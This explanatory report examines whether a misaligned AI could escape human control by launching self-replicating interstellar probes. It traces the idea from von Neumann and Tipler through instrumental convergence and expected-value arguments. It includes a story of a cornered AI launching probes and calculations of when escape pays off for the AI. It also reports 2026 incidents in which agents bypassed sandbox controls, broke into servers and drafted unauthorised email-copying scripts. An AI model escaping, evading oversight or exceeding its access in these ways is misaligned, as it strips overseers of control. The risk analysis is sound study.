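# Interstellar self-replicating probes as an irreversible escape for a rogue AI

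## What is the escape scenario, and what does it assume?

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star, builds copies of itself from the material there and sends the copies on to further stars. It is often called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on the theory of self-copying machines. Nobody has built one. In the escape scenario, an AI system that is losing a struggle for control on Earth, or expects to lose it, launches a few such probes to carry its goals to places that humans cannot reach in time. Humanity would keep the Earth but might lose much of what lies beyond it. The case for and against the scenario rests on calculation, engineering studies and argument, with very little observational evidence.

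A misaligned AI has goals that its makers, or humanity at large, would not endorse. If it also acts outside human control, it is a rogue AI. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI similarly defines "loss of control" as the point at which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. None of this requires the system to be conscious, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, and talk of what an AI "wants" is shorthand for the outcomes its actions steer towards. How likely such a system is to seek power is an open question. The same work cites Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is hard to justify extreme confidence either that the danger to humanity's survival is large or that there is none.

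### A launch, told as a story

Suppose that some decades from now robots run mines and factories on the Moon and the asteroids, and one AI system manages a large share of them. Its makers discover that its goals are not the ones they intended and begin to shut down its copies, one data centre after another. The system predicts that it will lose. Over its last few months, it uses a large laser array in space, which it still controls, to push thirty small probes towards ten nearby stars, three to each. Every probe carries a seed, the payload that must arrive intact to start an industrial base. The humans then win and delete every copy of the system they can find.

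The probes fly at half the speed of light. A little over eight years after launch, the first nears the closest star, brakes and lands on an asteroid. The seed unfolds solar cells, digs, refines metal, and builds bigger tools with smaller ones. Light from the braking takes another four years to reach Earth, so astronomers can see the arrival no earlier than twelve and a half years after launch, when the seed has already been working for about four years. Some decades or centuries later, the colony, which has no human inhabitants, has its own launcher and sends out new probes.

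Something similar could happen even if the AI weren't cornered. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) mentions an accident in which a self-improving AI with only a crude goal expands aggressively through space. A cornered AI would also have a motive for haste, and humans might defeat it at home and still lose elsewhere.

### Distances and speeds

A light-year is the distance light covers in a year, about 9.46 trillion kilometres. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.2 light-years away, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

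Voyager 1, the fastest spacecraft now leaving the Solar System, shows how far present technology is from these scales. According to NASA, it reached a distance of one light-day on 18 November 2026, after more than 49 years of flight, and it moves at about 61,000 kilometres an hour. That is less than 0.006 percent of the speed of light (c). Its next notable encounter is with the star Gliese 445, which it will pass at a distance of 1.7 light-years in 40,000 years, according to Engadget's *NASA's Voyager 1 space probe is now one light-day away from Earth*. The star's own motion accounts for most of that approach, since Gliese 445 is now about 17 light-years away and Voyager will cover only about 2.3 light-years in that time.

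The scenario's probes have to be thousands of times faster. This report considers a one-tonne probe at three speeds: 0.2c (slow), 0.5c (medium) and 0.9c (fast). One tonne is a round number that keeps the arithmetic simple, and no engineer has designed a probe to match it. The travel times below assume uninterrupted flight at constant speed and are measured by clocks on Earth.

| Craft | Speed | To the nearest star | Across the galaxy |
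|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | 0.000057c | 74,000 years | 1.8 billion years |
| Slow case | 0.2c | 21 years | 500,000 years |
| Medium case | 0.5c | 8.4 years | 200,000 years |
| Fast case | 0.9c | 4.7 years | 111,000 years |

Because clocks on a fast probe would run slow, the 4.7-year trip to the nearest star would take about two years on board. Stops along the way would lengthen the crossing of the galaxy, though perhaps by less than expected. *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), an article on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, cites the astrophysicist Michael Hart's estimate that probes travelling at 0.1c would fill the galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years, even with a pause at each new star.

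### Six conditions that must all hold

For the story to end as told, six things have to be true.

1. The AI wants to launch. Its goals must make a foothold at another star worth the cost and the risk of discovery. The evidence here is mostly argument about goals.
2. It can build a seed and a launcher, the fixed installation that brings a probe up to speed. This takes heavy industry, probably in space, and a great deal of energy.
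3. The seed survives the voyage and stops. It must come through years of dust and radiation and then shed all of its speed, with no launcher at the far end to help.
4. The seed builds a colony out of rock and starlight, with no spare parts from home and no advice that is less than years old.
5. Nobody destroys the probe or the colony. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), an essay on wars between galaxies by a writer who stresses that he is no physicist, argues that an arriving ship gives itself away when it brakes and then has to build an industry under fire. His ships are invading a defended galaxy. The nearest stars, as far as anyone knows, have no defenders, so the danger to the probe would come mainly from the Solar System it left.
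6. The colony spreads. If it stays at one star, the rogue AI has survived, but humanity has lost a single star system.

Surviving and spreading serve different goals. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues for small interstellar probes as backups, carrying archives and the means of repair, and distinguishes this from building a galactic empire. An AI that cared only about its own survival might stop at a handful of such backups. The large losses come from an AI whose goals have no natural stopping point.

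Because all six conditions must hold together, the argument is a conjunction, and its probability is a product:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(6, given 1 to 5)

The scenario's probability is the product of the six factors, so it can't be higher than the smallest of them and is usually lower. If every factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.53. If every factor is 0.5, it is 1 in 64. If five factors are certain and the sixth is 1 percent, the whole scenario has a probability of 1 percent.

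A sceptic can misuse this arithmetic, though. One can make almost anything look improbable by cutting it into enough steps and guessing a middling number for each. The factors in the formula are conditional, and some of them rise together: an AI that has managed to design a working seed and a launcher has probably also thought hard about how to brake. Numbers help as well. If each seed has only a 10 percent chance of founding a colony, and the failures are independent, then thirty seeds give a 96 percent chance of at least one success. (They are not independent if all thirty share a design flaw.)

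There are also several ways to meet some of the conditions. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilisation could send replicating probes to other galaxies, makes the most detailed engineering case for probes of this kind. It presents its plan as a "conjunction of designs", but notes that most of the parts have substitutes. For example, if nobody can make a rocket small enough to slip between the dust grains, somebody may find a way to shield a bigger one. This is a fair reply to doubts about the engineering, but it doesn't address whether the AI wants to launch or whether somebody shoots the probe down.

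An AI with a motive to launch is also less likely to have the means, which the story above leaves out. An AI weak enough to fear defeat may well be too weak to control a laser array in space, and one that controls such an array and the factories behind it may have little to fear. The scenario therefore needs a period in which the AI has the industry but could still lose it. This might happen during a conflict among several capable AI systems, or if an AI prepared its launcher early, as insurance, under cover of a legitimate project. In either case, human oversight has to fail well before the launch, because a launcher is hard to build unnoticed. Armstrong and Sandberg do not face this difficulty, because their launch is the joint project of a whole civilisation and nobody is trying to stop it.

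### The unproven seed

Much of the engineering depends on the working assumption that a compact, self-sufficient seed is possible. A seed is self-sufficient if it and the machines it builds can make every part they need, including computer chips, from local raw material. Nobody has shown that this can be done at any size, let alone with a one-tonne seed.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that self-replicating probes are feasible using what they call exploratory engineering, the study of devices that known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that humans can eventually control any process that occurs in nature, and can automate any task that can be performed. Nature already has many small self-replicators. An acorn, for example, can weigh as little as a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a very large structure, which then makes more acorns.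 From such examples they settle on a payload of 30 grams, with an upper bound of 500 tonnes taken from a design that Robert Freitas published in 1980. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly 17 million because the size of the payload needed is so uncertain.

The acorn is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it sprouts in soil, with water and air, and only has to make an oak. A seed on an asteroid would have to make mines, refineries, chips and eventually a launcher. Armstrong and Sandberg grant that an asteroid is a harsher place, but reply that the seed would have lasers and a detailed knowledge of chemistry. They also acknowledge that showing a device is compatible with physics is much easier than working out when, how or whether anyone could build it. They allow "the next few millennia" for self-replicators and AI.

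By their figures, a gram of DNA could hold some 10²¹ bits, so the AI and all its blueprints need weigh no more than a few grams. The hardware to run the AI is much heavier. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) estimated that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes if built between 2050 and 2060. According to Centauri Dreams, the probe they sketch has 40 tonnes of computers, 100 tonnes of radiators to shed the heat and 100 tonnes of solar cells, and its AI stays switched off during the cruise because it lacks power. Together, those parts weigh 240 tonnes, or 240 times as much as the one-tonne probe. A lighter seed might carry the AI as stored data, let a simpler program direct the first digging and build the big computer on arrival. This would demand more of the simpler program, which would have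 to cope with an asteroid that no one has ever seen up close.

Specialists disagree about how near such machines are. Ellery (2025), who works at a research centre devoted to self-replication, calls it a near-term capability for humanity in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* and thinks it may arrive before interstellar propulsion does. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) argues that von Neumann probes are far beyond present ability, because no machine humans have built can grow as even the simplest bacterium does. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) describes a middle course, in which the seed copies only some of its parts at first and reaches full self-replication gradually, as its infrastructure grows. This makes it easier to begin, but the seed must still bring from home whatever it cannot yet make.

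Living cells copy themselves from simple chemicals, so self-replication is possible in principle. But we can't infer from cells how heavy a self-replicating probe would have to be, and its mass determines which rogue AIs could launch one. If the smallest workable probe weighs 500 tonnes instead of one, reaching a given speed takes 500 times as much energy, and only an AI with far more resources could send it. If it takes something like an entire industrial economy to build another, no small probe will work and the scenario fails.

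### AI systems in 2026

Existing AI systems meet none of the physical conditions, though some have already broken out of the computers assigned to them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents bypassed the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that they ran code on dozens of its servers. OpenAI described the break-in as a by-product of their attempts to solve the test, so they do not seem to have been fleeing anything. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the state of California sued OpenAI on 16 November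 over at least 80 alleged incidents, and that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety. Two days later the company disclosed that another agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, considers the July break-in a significant loss of control and adds that such events have so far stayed in cyberspace. Nobody has reported an AI system that built hardware on its own initiative, let alone a spacecraft. Ellery doubts that language models are the right starting point, because they do not learn by sensing and moving in the physical world, and he expects a starship to need a different kind of AI.

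## Where did the idea of runaway probes come from?

Self-replicating probes are often named after John von Neumann, who worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could copy itself. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, Freitas and Merkle (2004) found no evidence that he ever connected these machines with interstellar travel. The idea of putting them on spacecraft came from other people, first science-fiction writers and then scientists.

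### How a machine can copy itself

To copy itself, a machine that builds things from instructions would need instructions for building itself. If those instructions are part of the machine, they must include a description of themselves, which must include a description of itself, and so on without end.

Von Neumann avoided the regress by using the instructions in two ways. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, summarises his simplest example, an abstract machine on a grid of squares. Its body is a box of 80 by 400 squares, and a tail of 150,000 squares holds coded instructions that describe the box but not the tail. The machine first follows the instructions, which turns the blank squares nearby into a new box. It then copies the tail without interpreting it and attaches the copy to the new box, so the new machine can reproduce in the same way.

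In von Neumann's other model, a robot takes parts from a well-supplied stockroom and assembles them into a second robot. Freitas points out that a probe would find no ready-made parts among the asteroids of another star, so it would have to carry far more information than either of these machines.

The scheme also explains how such machines might go wrong over many generations. Because each machine both follows the tail and copies it, an error in the tail changes the next machine and all of that machine's descendants. Most errors elsewhere are not passed on. Mutation in living things works in roughly the same way, and much of the later argument depends on this process.

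### Messengers, killers and explorers

Ronald Bracewell, a radio engineer, proposed in 1960 that a civilisation looking for others might do better to send a probe than a radio signal. In his account, quoted by Centauri Dreams, the probe waits in a planetary system until it picks up artificial radio signals, then sends them back to whoever made them. If the inhabitants repeat the signal once more, this confirms that they have heard the probe, and it begins its message, perhaps with a television image of a constellation. Bracewell's probe had to be clever, but its purpose was to communicate and it did not copy itself.

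The idea of probes that kill came from fiction. A. E. van Vogt's *Voyage of the Space Beagle* (1950) has self-replicating factories that eventually fill a galaxy, according to Freitas and Merkle. Fred Saberhagen's stories of the 1960s, collected in *Berserker* (1967), are about automated warships left over from an ancient alien war. Their builders are long dead, but the ships go on destroying whatever life they find, which is the task they were given. The term "berserker probe" comes from these stories and means a self-replicating probe that seeks out and destroys other life or civilisations.

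Michael Arbib was apparently the first researcher to suggest self-replicating probes in the scientific literature, in 1974. He imagined machines that would build copies of themselves out of interstellar gas each time they had travelled a fixed distance, so that a growing sphere of them would keep the same density throughout. He also asked, "What if they start to mutate?", so worry about malfunction is as old as the scientific proposal. Freitas and Merkle suggest, not very seriously, calling the probes "Arbib machines", though they concede that Arbib may have taken the idea from novelists.

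Freitas's 1980 paper was the first quantitative engineering study of a self-replicating interstellar probe. He took Daedalus, a British design for a fusion-powered craft that would fly past another star, and enlarged it until it could stop, land a seed on the moon of a giant planet and grow a factory there to build the next probe. The resulting probe would be enormous and take centuries to reproduce. He meant it to look for life, and his main precaution was against faulty copying. The seed carries six separate memory stores, each with a full description of the probe. The computers read two of them at random, and if the two disagree, a third breaks the tie. Before a new probe leaves, its six stores receive data checked against at least three of the originals.

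Valdes and Freitas gave a practical reason for letting probes copy themselves. In *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980), they concluded that self-replicating probes were better than single-use Bracewell probes for searching more than 1,000 stars at distances beyond 100 light-years. For a smaller search, building every probe at home could make more sense.

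### Tipler, Sagan and the prudent aliens

In the same year, the physicist Frank Tipler used the replicator to argue that humans are alone. Michael Hart had argued in 1975 that because there are no aliens on Earth, there are probably none in the galaxy. Tipler added a way for aliens to get here using few resources. A civilisation would need to build only enough probes to ensure that one copied itself at another star. That probe's descendants could then spread through the rest of the galaxy using no more of the civilisation's resources.

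In a passage quoted in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, Tipler assumes that his probe carries a universal constructor with roughly human intelligence. A universal constructor is a machine that can build any device from a program and raw materials. He expected one within a century, "according to the experts", and thought it could explore or colonise the galaxy in under 300 million years with the rockets of his day. He suggested it could also build a Coca-Cola advertisement a thousand miles across, in orbit around an inhabited planet, to get the inhabitants' attention. Many people came to credit Tipler with inventing the self-replicating probe. He had not mentioned the earlier work and, according to Freitas and Merkle, corrected this 13 years later.

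Tipler (1981) published a short version of the argument, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, in the magazine Physics Today. It drew many letters, which the magazine printed in March 1982. In the first, *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, Preuss and Bolin welcomed a challenge to the usual optimism about aliens. The radio astronomer Frank Drake objected that Tipler treated whatever is possible as inevitable, and doubted that anybody would pay for such a mission. The astrophysicist Jonathan Katz complained that nobody had any idea how to build a machine that could make rockets from raw rock.

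In May 1981, two years before Carl Sagan's better-known reply, the physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford wrote the letter that bears most directly on runaway probes. He argued that cosmic rays would damage the probes' instructions and that no copying process is perfect, so the probes would mutate as living things do. They might change their motivations or compete with their makers for raw material, and one might return home deranged and start destroying the biosphere. He concluded that a society able to plan for a thousand years would keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs (very roughly a thousand light-years) of home, if it launched them at all. Three other correspondents, the Nadjs, thought the probes would solve the problem themselves, because the mechanism by which a probe recognised its own kind would eventually fail. The probes would then start to consume one another,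 since a finished machine is a richer source of parts than a rock.

Sagan and William Newman published their reply, *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, in 1983. Wiley (2011) summarises their argument in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*. A mutation might lead the probes to wipe out their makers' home world, or to break any limit on their reproduction and turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Any wise civilisation would foresee this and never build them. Sagan and Newman thus used the danger of replicators to defend the existence of aliens, since the absence of probes is no evidence against aliens too prudent to send them.

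The word "any" weakens this reply, because Sagan and Newman needed every capable civilisation to hold back, including the careless ones, and a single exception in the galaxy's history would be enough for Tipler's argument. The astronomer and novelist David Brin called the general point the principle of non-exclusiveness, meaning that alien species will not all behave the same way.

The dispute between Sagan and Tipler was never settled. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, describes it as a clash of principles, in which Sagan argued that Earth is unlikely to be special and Tipler preferred the simplest explanation of what we see. Ellery believes that Sagan's view prevailed largely because people liked Sagan and were put off the other side by Tipler's theology and Hart's white-supremacist leanings. Ellery is not neutral, as he recalls in an editorial, *The prospect of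 von neumann probes* (2022), that he was a "staunch Saganite" until he read Tipler as a student. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler still maintains that if aliens existed, they would be here.

*The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) reviewed the whole controversy in the same year as Sagan and Newman's reply. Brin accepted that if slow interstellar settlement is possible, travellers or their "machine surrogates" should be all over the galaxy by now. One explanation he considered for their absence was "deadly probes", which brought Saberhagen's berserkers into the scientific debate. In Brin's summary, which a Centauri Dreams reader quotes from Wikipedia, nobody hears alien radio because the aliens "were killed shortly after discovering radio".

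### From alien machines to our own

Most of this discussion concerned dangerous machines built by other civilizations, but some writers also considered the danger from our own. Benford expected humans to face trouble from self-reproducing machines on Earth within the next century, and credited the physicist Freeman Dyson with pointing this out years earlier. Eric Jones and Barham Smith, writing from Los Alamos in the same set of letters, asked in passing how anyone could guarantee that the machines would not turn on us. They thought this question less important than their prediction that human migrants would soon follow the probes.

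In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described a version of the danger that starts on Earth. His replicators were microscopic machines that assemble things molecule by molecule. They needed no spacecraft or intelligence to become a threat, only a way out of the laboratory. An escaped "bacterium" of this kind, tough and able to digest almost anything, might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as "grey goo", a term Drexler later wished he had never used. Universe Today reports that he thought the doomsday version unlikely but wanted people to take it seriously.

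Other writers about intelligent machines were hopeful. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), welcomed the prospect of robots succeeding humans. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, designed a spacecraft around a powerful AI and listed three things it might do: explore, prepare the ground for human settlers, or copy itself and colonise star systems for itself. He called the last two speculative, but he treated all three as mission objectives and listed colonisation by an AI for itself as an option rather than a hazard.

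Armstrong and Sandberg extended the idea to an intergalactic scale. *Dyson Spheres, Von Neumann Probes, and Fermi Paradox* (2012) summarises a talk in which Armstrong argued that a civilisation not much more advanced than ours could start and finish launching trillions of probes towards other galaxies within 10,000 years. The pair's 2013 paper worked out the engineering. Both the talk and the paper contributed to the old debate about aliens, since aliens could have done long ago whatever humans could do. But the builders in their worked example could equally be our own descendants, so it is natural to ask what else on Earth might use the same plan.

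Writers on AI risk had meanwhile developed the other half of the escape scenario, a machine that turns against its makers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that an AI much more capable than humans might be misaligned and resist correction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that such a system, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same year, forecasts events by date, and misaligned AI systems take over in one of its endings. All three works are mainly about the struggle on Earth.

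Sagan and Newman's argument relies on a civilisation holding back because the probes might endanger its home world. That reason does not apply to a rogue AI trying to escape from that world. The AI might worry that mutated copies would one day threaten its own goals, but it could accept that risk if the alternative is deletion.

### Malfunction and intention

People often conflate two fears in this history. A replicator might spread because it has malfunctioned, or because a capable mind wants it to. Arbib, Benford, Sagan and Newman mainly feared a malfunction, as did Drexler, more or less, while the escape scenario is about a capable mind spreading replicators on purpose.

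| | Spread by malfunction | Spread by intention |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A copying error, damage or a failed limit | Before the first launch, the AI already has a goal that humans would reject |
| Intelligence needed | Little | Enough to plan around obstacles |
| Effect of more accurate copying | A runaway becomes less likely | The harmful goal survives intact |
| Effect of a built-in limit on copying | It stops a runaway, unless the limit also fails | Little, since the AI can leave it out |

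Even the berserker hypothesis, the idea that killer probes account for the silence of the sky, has one version in which the probes malfunction and another in which they are built to kill. Universe Today describes machines that "run amok" and become hostile to life. The Wikipedia passage quoted by the Centauri Dreams reader instead describes a paranoid species that sends out probes to exterminate any rivals. Fear of malfunction could also lead a civilisation to build killer probes deliberately. Another reader of the same site imagines this using the "quib-quib", an anti-berserker robot from one of Saberhagen's stories. A cautious civilisation finds a harmless probe in its system, decides that it will one day mutate into a berserker, and builds a machine to hunt down all such probes and their makers. That machine then behaves very much like a berserker, even though it is working as designed.

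A rogue AI complicates the distinction a little. If its training gave it a goal that nobody intended, its makers could fairly say that it had malfunctioned. But that malfunction happens once, before launch, and the probes can spread without another. Copying errors, however, can arise in any generation and at any star.

Safeguards that work against an accidental runaway may be useless against a deliberate one. Ellery has proposed a limit modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. Each probe's memory would begin with a tail of blank cells, and the copying mechanism would always skip the first cell, so every generation would lose one blank. When the blanks ran out, copying would start to destroy the probe's instructions. The designers could therefore set the number of generations by choosing the length of the tail. Ellery concedes in *The prospect of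 von neumann probes* that cancers sometimes get around the biological version, and that a probe would need several further layers of protection. His limit might well stop an accidental runaway, but an AI designing its own probes would leave it out.

### Is the fear of mutating probes a prejudice?

Wiley thinks that much of the fear of malfunction comes from "biological bias", the belief that computers cannot have the power, generality or richness of a human mind. People may grant for the sake of argument that a probe is intelligent, he says, then criticise it as if it were a stupid machine. In his view, a probe built by a civilisation thousands of years ahead of ours should be at least as bright as a human and should notice when one of its offspring is dangerously abnormal. He argues that if we can't imagine a group of "brilliant and wise humans" exploring the galaxy and turning into a cancer,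 we should not expect it of the probes.

A letter in The New York Review of Books, replying to the science writer Martin Gardner, took a similar idea further. It argued that an intelligent machine would be a person and that nobody may restrict a person's reproduction. Even if a machine had such rights, though, it could still be dangerous to its neighbours.

Wiley also gives two arguments that don't depend on anyone's prejudice. Tipler had already suggested that designers could make any mutated copy stillborn, and Wiley adds that a checksum might be enough. (A checksum is a short number computed from a body of data, which almost always changes if the data change.) Wiley also compares runaway probes with cancer. Filling the galaxy with one probe per star would take about 100 billion copies. Cells in a human body divide about 10 million billion times in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and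 many people never get cancer. If probes copied themselves only as reliably as cells do, the risk of a runaway anywhere in the galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. Wiley expects engineers to do much better than that.

His criticism is fair to some of his targets. A probe that can run an industry at another star is not much like a virus, and it could check its own instructions carefully. But the cancer comparison assumes, without showing, that copying a probe is as reliable as dividing a cell. If one copying in a billion produced a runaway, 100 billion copyings would produce about a hundred. In a body, neighbouring cells and the immune system also destroy many faulty cells, and a tumour normally dies with its host. A faulty probe alone at a distant star would have nobody to stop it, and a single runaway might be enough to start an unchecked spread.

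Wiley's test about wise humans is weaker still. Groups of brilliant people have broken with the countries that sent them out, and someone with no prejudice against computers could imagine machines doing the same over a hundred thousand years. The test depends mostly on the word "wise", which assumes that the explorers have good aims to begin with. Intelligence would help a probe recognise an offspring that departed from its parent's goals, but it would not ensure that those goals were good for humans.

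Wiley lists three ways a cancerous probe could arise: a malevolent civilisation releases one deliberately, a reckless one puts self-replication into a crude machine, or a very advanced one builds a brilliant probe for benevolent exploration. He dismisses the first because, as he correctly notes, neither side in the debate had it in mind. A rogue AI combines the hostile purpose of the first case with the brilliant machine of the third. Wiley trusts advanced probes because they are intelligent and can catch errors in their own copies. In a rogue AI's probes, those same abilities would make the probes harder to stop, because they would keep the AI's goal from drifting.

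## Why would a misaligned AI want to launch probes to other stars?

A misaligned AI could have reason to launch probes to other stars even if its goals had nothing to do with space. Stars hold a great deal of energy and matter, and a copy of the AI several light-years away would be very hard to delete. How strong these reasons are depends on the AI's goals, how it is faring on Earth and what it would have to give up to launch the probes.

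### Instrumental convergence

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental goals. For example, an AI that calculates digits of pi and an AI that makes paperclips would both have reason to get more energy, so they could do more, and to stop their makers from deleting them.

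Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, found the word misleading because it suggests that the AI feels an urge. Filling out tax returns serves many human goals, he noted, but we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to do it. Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, a very capable AI could have a goal that humans find pointless, and becoming more intelligent would not change that goal.

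Bostrom also argued that expansion by probe might be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of marginal value, since one successful launch could be enough to settle much of the universe. He had in mind an AI with no serious rivals, and he warned that competition complicates the argument, as it would for a rogue AI that fears defeat.

### Resources, backup and denial

An AI might launch probes to get more resources. This motive is strongest if the AI has an unbounded goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and doesn't care where the paperclips are, because bringing resources home from another star would take a lot of time and energy. Bostrom argues that even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources, for instance to build defences or to run computers that work out how to manage the planet better. This argument is more convincing for nearby stars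 than for the far side of the galaxy, where sending a question and getting an answer back would take more than 100,000 years.

A seed could also be a backup against defeat. In this case, the AI may have a satiable goal, one that some finite amount fully satisfies. Software can be copied, so the survival of a particular machine matters less to the AI than the survival of something that pursues the same goal. A seed that carries the goal to another star would be enough. Satiable goals can still use up a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants only 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep checking that there are 32, with ever smaller gains in certainty, as long as checking has no downside. Extra backups are similar, since each makes survival a little more certain.

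The remaining motive is to deny the stars to others. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. If humans settled a thousand stars, they could build such a rival at any of them. Some goals also depend on what others do. An AI that wanted as few paperclips as possible to exist would have to stop others from making them, so it would need its probes to reach the stars first, and a single hidden backup would be of little use.

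### What is one seed worth?

Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of keeping one star, the Sun, and a seed has a 1 percent chance of winning 10¹¹ stars, roughly a galaxy's worth. These numbers are invented. Assume also that the two chances are independent and, for now, that launching has no downside.

If the AI values stars linearly, so that two are exactly twice as good as one, the expected values are:

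keeping the Sun: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

launching the seed: 0.01 × 10¹¹ = 10⁹

On these figures, the seed is worth two billion times as much as the AI's prospects on Earth, so the AI should launch even if that made its defeat there certain. It should still launch if the seed had only one chance in 100 billion of succeeding. Many people would take that as a sign that something is wrong with valuing stars linearly.

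If one star is enough to satisfy the AI, the seed matters only if the AI loses at home:

(1 − 0.5) × 0.01 = 0.005

The seed raises the AI's chance of holding at least one star from 50 to 50.5 percent. Thirty seeds with independent chances of success would raise it to about 63 percent. That is a useful backup, but launching could now lower the AI's chances at home. If launching a single seed lowered them by more than about half a percentage point, the AI would do better not to launch.

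Even an AI with a modest goal has a reason to launch if it is losing. If its chance of keeping the Sun has dropped to 1 percent, the seed is worth as much to it as the whole struggle on Earth.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) similarly contrasts agents that are "easy to please" with those that are "hard to please". An easy-to-please agent finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible and mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, so it would value a backup. A hard-to-please agent finds most outcomes nearly worthless and wants better odds of the few it prizes, so a small chance of gaining a galaxy might appeal to it.

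The linear calculation has a serious flaw because it treats victory at home as worth only one star. An AI that had secured the Solar System could launch later, with better probes and nobody trying to stop it. If victory would eventually bring the same 10¹¹ stars, the AI is in much the same position as the one that wants a single star, but with a galaxy at stake. An early seed then adds half a percentage point to its chance of getting the galaxy, so it should not launch if doing so would lower its chance of winning at home by more than about half a point. Even an AI with an unbounded goal therefore has good reason to wait, unless it expects to lose or expects somebody else to take the stars in the meantime.

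### Impatience and risk aversion

An AI might care less about a star it will hold in 500 years than about one it holds today. Suppose the value of a star falls by a fixed fraction, r, for each year of waiting. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* gives a figure of about 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years. At that density, probes spreading from the Sun at 0.5c without ever stopping would have reached about 0.00125 × t³ stars after t years. Discounting each star by the year of its capture and adding them up gives:

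discounted number of stars ≈ 0.0075 / r³

At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the whole galaxy is worth about 7,500 stars held today. A seed with a 1 percent chance of taking the galaxy is worth about 75 stars, far more than half a star at home. At 10 percent a year, the galaxy is worth 7.5 stars and the seed 0.075. The seed is worth the same as half a star at home when the rate is a little over 5 percent. Real probes would have to stop to build copies, which would lower the seed's value further.

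Bostrom argues that discounting would not by itself halt an expansion. The benefit of a probe sent 100 million years from now is tiny in today's terms, but the same discount applies to the resources used to launch it. So if launching is worthwhile once, it should stay worthwhile later. Whether the first launch is worthwhile still depends on how long the AI must wait for a return.

An AI could also be risk-averse, valuing each additional star less than the one before. The table below compares several ways of valuing stars, again assuming that an AI that wins at home gets one star and never launches probes later. The last column gives the lowest chance of keeping the Sun, down from 50 percent, that the AI would accept in order to launch.

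| How the AI values stars | Value of its prospects at home | Value the seed adds | Lowest acceptable chance at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 0.5 | 1,000,000,000 | 0% |
| Equally, discounted at 1% a year | 0.5 | 75 | 0% |
| Equally, discounted at 10% a year | 0.5 | 0.075 | 42.5% |
| By the square root of their number | 0.5 | 3,200 | 0% |
| By the natural logarithm of one plus their number | 0.35 | 0.25 | 14% |
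| One is enough | 0.5 | 0.005 | 49.5% |

Moderate risk aversion changes little. If the AI values stars by the square root of their number, a galaxy is worth only about 316,000 times as much as one star, but the seed is still clearly the better choice. The choice becomes close only with something like a logarithm. Putting an upper limit on the AI's satisfaction doesn't necessarily help. If the AI were half satisfied at a billion stars, one star would be worth almost nothing to it, and it would still gamble on the seed. Nobody knows which row, if any, would describe a real AI, since no developer has trained a system to choose between numbers of stars.

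### Does an AI that wants distant galaxies have to hurry?

The universe's expansion is accelerating, so more and more galaxies are becoming too distant for anything launched from here to ever reach. Soares uses this to explain why an AI with no feelings about humanity might burn the biosphere for fuel. The extra energy could speed up its thinking, its engineering or its probes, letting it reach more galaxies before they were too far away. By his rough recollection, burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day.

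A commenter on Soares's post accepts that speed has some value but thinks the amounts involved are minuscule. He guesses that keeping the Earth habitable for humans would slow the AI by closer to a month than a year. But he thinks speed could be crucial between rivals, because a side that moves a couple of days faster might end up with a much larger share of everything. Soares replies that he does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

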